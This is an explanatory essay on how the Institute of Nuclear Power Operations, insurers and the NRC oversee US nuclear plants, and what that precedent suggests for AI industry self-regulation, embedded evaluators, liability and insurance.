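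Most INPO inspectors have worked at other plants. Each team of about twenty includes permanent staff, employees on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and visitors who join for a single inspection and cannot work for the utility that owns the plant. They study the plant's data for two weeks, spend two weeks on site, and take another week or two to write and review their report. On site, they watch crews handle simulated emergencies and check how well the staff learn from events elsewhere. INPO avoids checklists because it does not want plants to aim only to meet a minimum standard.

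INPO then grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. Each November its president meets the utilities' chief executives in private and tells them every site's grade. In 2010 there were 26 chief executives. About 40 per cent of sites had a 1, slightly more had a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain the problem to the others at the meeting. A 5 leads to a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. The public never learns the grades, and when INPO passes on a lesson to other plants it removes the site's name.

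Plants with better grades also pay lower insurance premiums. Utilities insure their plants against damage through a company they own jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, whose representatives may look at the grades at least once a year. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and none has ever tried.

INPO relies on the NRC for legal force. It meets the NRC four times a year and informs it of serious problems at particular plants. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO inspectors began reporting widespread problems in December 1984, including workers asleep on duty. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. The National Commission treats this as the moment when the industry learned how much influence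 INPO had. But INPO had pressed the company privately for more than two years without getting the problems fixed, and the company yielded only after the NRC had closed the plant.

### Why utilities agreed to inspect one another

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the classic account of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees found that utilities worked in isolation before the Three Mile Island accident, and afterwards realised that one badly run plant could ruin them all.

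Some simple arithmetic shows why this gave them a reason to interfere in one another's plants. Suppose that an accident costs the plant's owner $L$ and each of the other $N-1$ utilities $c$, and that a safety measure lowers the chance of an accident by $d$. The owner saves $dL$ on average, but the industry as a whole saves

$$d\,[L + (N-1)c]$$

Suppose an accident at one of 26 utilities would cost its owner $2 billion and each of the other utilities $500 million. A measure that lowers the chance of the accident by 1 in 1,000 would then save the owner an expected $2 million and the industry as a whole $14.5 million. If the measure costs $10 million, the owner has no financial reason to adopt it, but the other utilities have good reason to make it do so.

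In his 2015 presentation *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed other conditions that helped it: a shared crisis, a strong leader in W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made membership compulsory in practice. Utilities also served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect. For these reasons, Ellis doubted that other industries could copy INPO, although medicine, oil refining and oil exploration had all considered it.

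The oil industry's attempt supports that doubt. The National Commission recommended a safety institute independent of the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for oil companies and had a record of opposing stricter rules. In 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute.

### How much INPO improved safety

American reactors ran better after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. According to Claims Journal (2010), they operated about 60 per cent of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90 per cent by the late 2000s. Automatic emergency shutdowns at a typical plant fell from about seven a year to none, and workers' radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of its earlier level.

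It is much harder to establish how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC was also tightening its rules and inspections during the same years. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits stricter enforcement and protesters who had learned enough engineering to identify faults in particular plants.

Utilities also had commercial reasons to improve. Camacho quotes an INPO executive, Jeff Place, who puts the cost of recovering from a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million, so seven a year would cost a plant $70 million. Shorter and less frequent refuelling stops also account for some of the gain. A plant that stops for 60 days every year to refuel loses 16 per cent of its time, while one that stops for 30 days every eighteen months loses less than 6 per cent. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found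 in 2012 that reactors became about 10 per cent more efficient when states deregulated electricity and larger companies bought the plants. INPO's members had already been inspecting one another for well over a decade when this happened, so the inspections had still left room for a large improvement.

The direct evidence that INPO works is mainly testimony and modelling. A 1998 MIT modelling study found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, calls INPO's inspections "way more intrusive" than his own agency's. He may be right, but he is also citing the industry's safety culture to justify fewer NRC inspections, and INPO has never had to work without a strong regulator. INPO has also missed serious problems. Its inspectors visited Davis-Besse for years while a leak corroded the lid of the reactor vessel. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused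 INPO of inspecting some plants without enough rigour and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

INPO probably made reactors safer, because it gave operators a way to learn from one another that they had lacked in 1979, but nobody can say how much of the improvement it accounts for.

### David Victor's proposal for AI

David Victor, who teaches public policy at the University of California San Diego, argued in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 that AI companies should build their own INPO. He sits on INPO's independent advisory board, so he knows it well but is not a neutral judge. He says regulation has two jobs, learning about new risks and enforcing rules with penalties. INPO does the first, and Victor thinks AI companies could start doing the same without waiting for Congress. Because a few companies control most of frontier AI, he would begin with the big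 American ones and expand later.

The main difficulty is competition. No utility in Ohio gained customers when the reactor in Pennsylvania failed, but when one company's chatbot fails, its customers can switch to another company's within minutes. In the formula above, $c$ is then negative, because a company benefits from a rival's failure and has no financial reason to help prevent it. A disaster would probably make $c$ positive again, since frightened voters are unlikely to distinguish between developers. AI companies therefore have a reason to police one another's most dangerous practices, but much less reason to share what they know about ordinary faults, which would teach them the most before a disaster.

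Victor expects that companies won't want to lend their best engineers or reveal trade secrets, and he suggests offering good salaries to hire engineers who worry about AI safety. INPO also matches industry pay, but its entire 2010 budget was about $250,000 per employee, far less than leading AI researchers earn.

Victor also points out a weakness in his case. He told KPBS in *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?* that nearly every successful example of self-regulation had a government ready to step in. Electricity companies, for example, organised themselves to make the grid more reliable after a huge blackout in the north-east because they expected stricter regulation otherwise. He sees little sign of such a threat in Washington, and doubts that any AI incident so far has been serious enough to prompt companies to act.

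Victor also separates the risks of operating a technology from those of inventing one. INPO deals with operation, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so an AI body that looked only at products in use would have missed it. He would look to fields such as genetic engineering for ways to govern invention.

New reactor companies are now a test of whether newcomers will join a body like INPO without an accident of their own. By April 2026, of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, said it was too early to commit. Many of these companies have never built a reactor, and Silicon Valley entrepreneurs founded several, so they resemble AI developers more than the utilities of 1979 did. In July, however, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company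 to join INPO as an operating member (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News, 2026). It had begun building a plant in Wyoming three months earlier. Others may join once they have plants to insure.

### What AI has so far

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the nearest thing to an industry body for AI. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous abilities. The Forum does not inspect or grade its members.

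In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Alina Maria Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a report that the body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. This model is more ambitious than INPO, but it depends on law. Brokers must join the authority to do business with the public, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI authority without legal backing could not stop a member from leaving.

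Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each promised to monitor its models during training and use, put an internal team in charge of those controls, let an outside party assess them, and report the findings to a board committee. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* argues that these promises add little to what the companies had already said, and that a clause committing them to meet regularly to set safety standards may matter more. Competitors that agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, and a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of conspiring to reduce the quality of their products. The clause might serve as government permission to cooperate, though no court has yet said so.

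| What INPO, insurers and the NRC do | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Experts from other plants inspect from the inside | Embedded evaluators | Each company chooses its evaluators and agrees the terms with them |
| INPO circulates lessons from events | Frontier Model Forum, companies' own posts | Companies decide what to share |
| Chief executives see one another's grades | Regular meetings under the accord | No grades |
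| Insurers charge badly run plants more | None of similar weight | Developers can operate without such cover |
| The NRC can close a plant | Government orders in individual cases | No US agency routinely inspects or licenses models |

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would have them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testers used to see only the finished model, shortly before release. Testing at that stage could not have revealed the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development.

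Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive employee-level access and would publish its findings. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluating Anthropic. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* put METR's team at six people and doubted that they could audit a leading AI company. By comparison, an INPO inspection of a single nuclear site takes twenty people five or six weeks, or 100 to 120 person-weeks. Six people would need four to five months to do the same amount of work.

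It is also unclear how independent the evaluators are. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and runs a joint business group with it. The nonprofit groups may use their own funds. The companies INPO inspects also fund it, but 26 utilities shared the cost, so INPO could offend one without losing much of its income. An evaluator with one large client risks losing more.

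OpenAI signed the agreements for its own pilot with four outside groups on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of the access Altman had promised. A month earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make other employees reluctant to talk to evaluators, and much of the benefit of working inside a company comes from frank conversations with its staff.

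Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test the developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. INPO, by contrast, keeps its grades secret so that plants will be candid. It can do this because the NRC publishes its own inspection reports. The US has no such regulator for AI, so the public would have only the evaluators' reports.

Governments have begun to fill some of the gaps. Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, which the state can enforce in court, unlike the accord. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models with government resources, but it relies on the companies' cooperation and cannot block a release. The European Commission has more authority, because the EU's AI Act lets it demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk.

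About 400 scientists called on 13 October 2026 for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, arguing that voluntary promises were not enough (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026, citing Reuters). On 4 December, King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI with executives from the main developers. One principle is that developers and those who deploy their models should share responsibility for foreseeable harm. The guidelines are not meant to shape future regulation (The National, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026).

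### Liability and insurance

Liability law can also push companies towards safety by making them pay for the harm they cause. In 1957, insurers could not cover a large reactor accident, and utilities would not build without cover. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required a utility to buy the private insurance available, at first $60 million. The Act provided up to $500 million of government money on top of that and capped total liability at the sum of the two.

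In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share of accident coverage with money from the industry. Every reactor owner must now contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. When utilities created INPO, they probably feared losing the right to run their plants much more than they feared these payments. Each owner would have had to pay at most $5 million per reactor for an accident, and private insurance covered the claims from Three Mile Island. Jack Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, nonetheless thinks this "suicide pact" explains why utilities created INPO. Today the contribution is about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total available to about $16 billion.

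*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar scheme for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for "critical AI occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, so victims would not need to prove carelessness. Liability would be exclusive, meaning victims could sue only the developer, and limited to a fixed sum. The law would require developers to insure against it.

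The proposal addresses a weakness in ordinary liability, which is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of harm and the developer is worth $500 billion. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $500 million, so it will spend too little on prevention. Insurance requirements also help with the winner's curse, in which the developer that most underestimates a project's danger is the most likely to go ahead with it. An insurer that has studied all the developers can charge that one more.

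Insurance is a weak remedy for the largest harms. A pool as big as the nuclear one would cover less than 1 per cent of a $2 trillion loss, so most victims would go unpaid. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that a liability cap limits what a company pays but not the harm it can do. They suggest rewarding developers that have certified safety practices by giving the cap only to them.

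Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor their clients, advise them on prevention and lobby for stricter rules. Insurers in nuclear power did much of this, but they used INPO's grades and the NRC's inspections to help set prices, and an AI insurer would have neither. The insurance that supports INPO also covers damage to the owner's plant, which was most of the damage at Three Mile Island. An AI model's failures seldom damage its developer's property, so most of the financial pressure on AI companies would have to come from the law.

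### Whether haste or regulation ended the boom

By Ellis's count, American utilities ordered 237 reactors between 1965 and 1978 and later cancelled 97 of them. People draw opposite lessons from this, depending on what they think went wrong.

One view is that haste destroyed public trust. The reactor that failed at Three Mile Island dated from the boom. It produced about 900 MWe, received its construction permit in 1969 and had been in commercial service for only three months. Before the accident, about 60 per cent of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants and 30 per cent opposed it. Just afterwards, opinion was evenly split at about 45 per cent each. Support recovered for a few months and then fell again. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident, and the plant's spokesmen made matters worse by giving reassurances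 that they had to withdraw. The NRC did not authorise another new plant until 2012.

Reactor orders began to decline before the accident, though the accident may have prevented a recovery. Utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 but only thirteen in total from 1975 to 1978. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it in ten years. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell to about 3 per cent, which doubles demand in 23 years, and high interest rates made long projects more expensive. Utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered.

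The other view is that regulation made nuclear power too expensive. The analyst Charles Komanoff calculated in 1981 that the real cost of building a kilowatt of nuclear capacity rose by about 140 per cent between 1971 and 1978, twice as fast as the cost of coal capacity. He attributed this largely to new safety requirements. On Long Island, a utility spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham plant but never ran it commercially. The county government had refused to take part in the evacuation planning that the NRC had required since Three Mile Island.

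This view has a serious moral argument behind it. One widely cited estimate, based on European data, is that coal power causes about 25 deaths from air pollution and accidents per terawatt-hour of electricity. If the 97 cancelled plants had each produced 1,000 MWe for 70 per cent of the time, they would have generated nearly 600 terawatt-hours a year, and replacing that much coal power would have saved about 15,000 lives a year. The true figure must be much lower, because utilities cancelled many of these plants for lack of demand, but it could still be large compared with the harm from American reactor accidents.

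Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in 2020 that falling productivity on building sites, as well as regulation, contributed to the higher costs. France built 58 reactors at home from an American type of design, in standard sizes of 900, 1,300 and 1,450 MWe. It also moved quickly, but it repeated one design many times before building larger reactors. Its costs rose less, and none of the 58 has melted down.

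The two explanations also overlap, because haste was part of what made regulation expensive. The Atomic Energy Commission had issued permits with safety questions still open, so new rules arrived while utilities were building the plants. Komanoff also saw that more reactors would have needed stricter rules even without the haste. If each reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year, ten reactors will have about one accident a century and a hundred will have about one a decade. Regulators had to make each plant safer just to keep the total risk the same.

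The nuclear precedent suggests that the public could lose trust in all AI companies after an accident at one of them, which is a reason to create something like INPO before an accident happens. But an accident might hurt AI companies less than nuclear accidents hurt utilities. A utility that gave up on nuclear power could burn coal, whereas many businesses would have no good substitute for AI. Nuclear opponents could also object at public licensing hearings, and American AI law has no equivalent. And if the US stopped, developers in other countries could continue. Companies that believe they would survive a disaster have less reason to join a body that inspects them.

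The second lesson is that governments can lose large benefits by regulating badly, for instance by keeping limits that research has shown to be too strict, as the NRC did with emergency cooling. This lesson also applies differently to AI. New requirements cost AI companies less to meet, because safeguards are easier to change in a model than in a finished plant, but delay may hurt them more. A reactor that opened a year late could still sell power for forty years, but a model held back for a year would be out of date before anyone used it.
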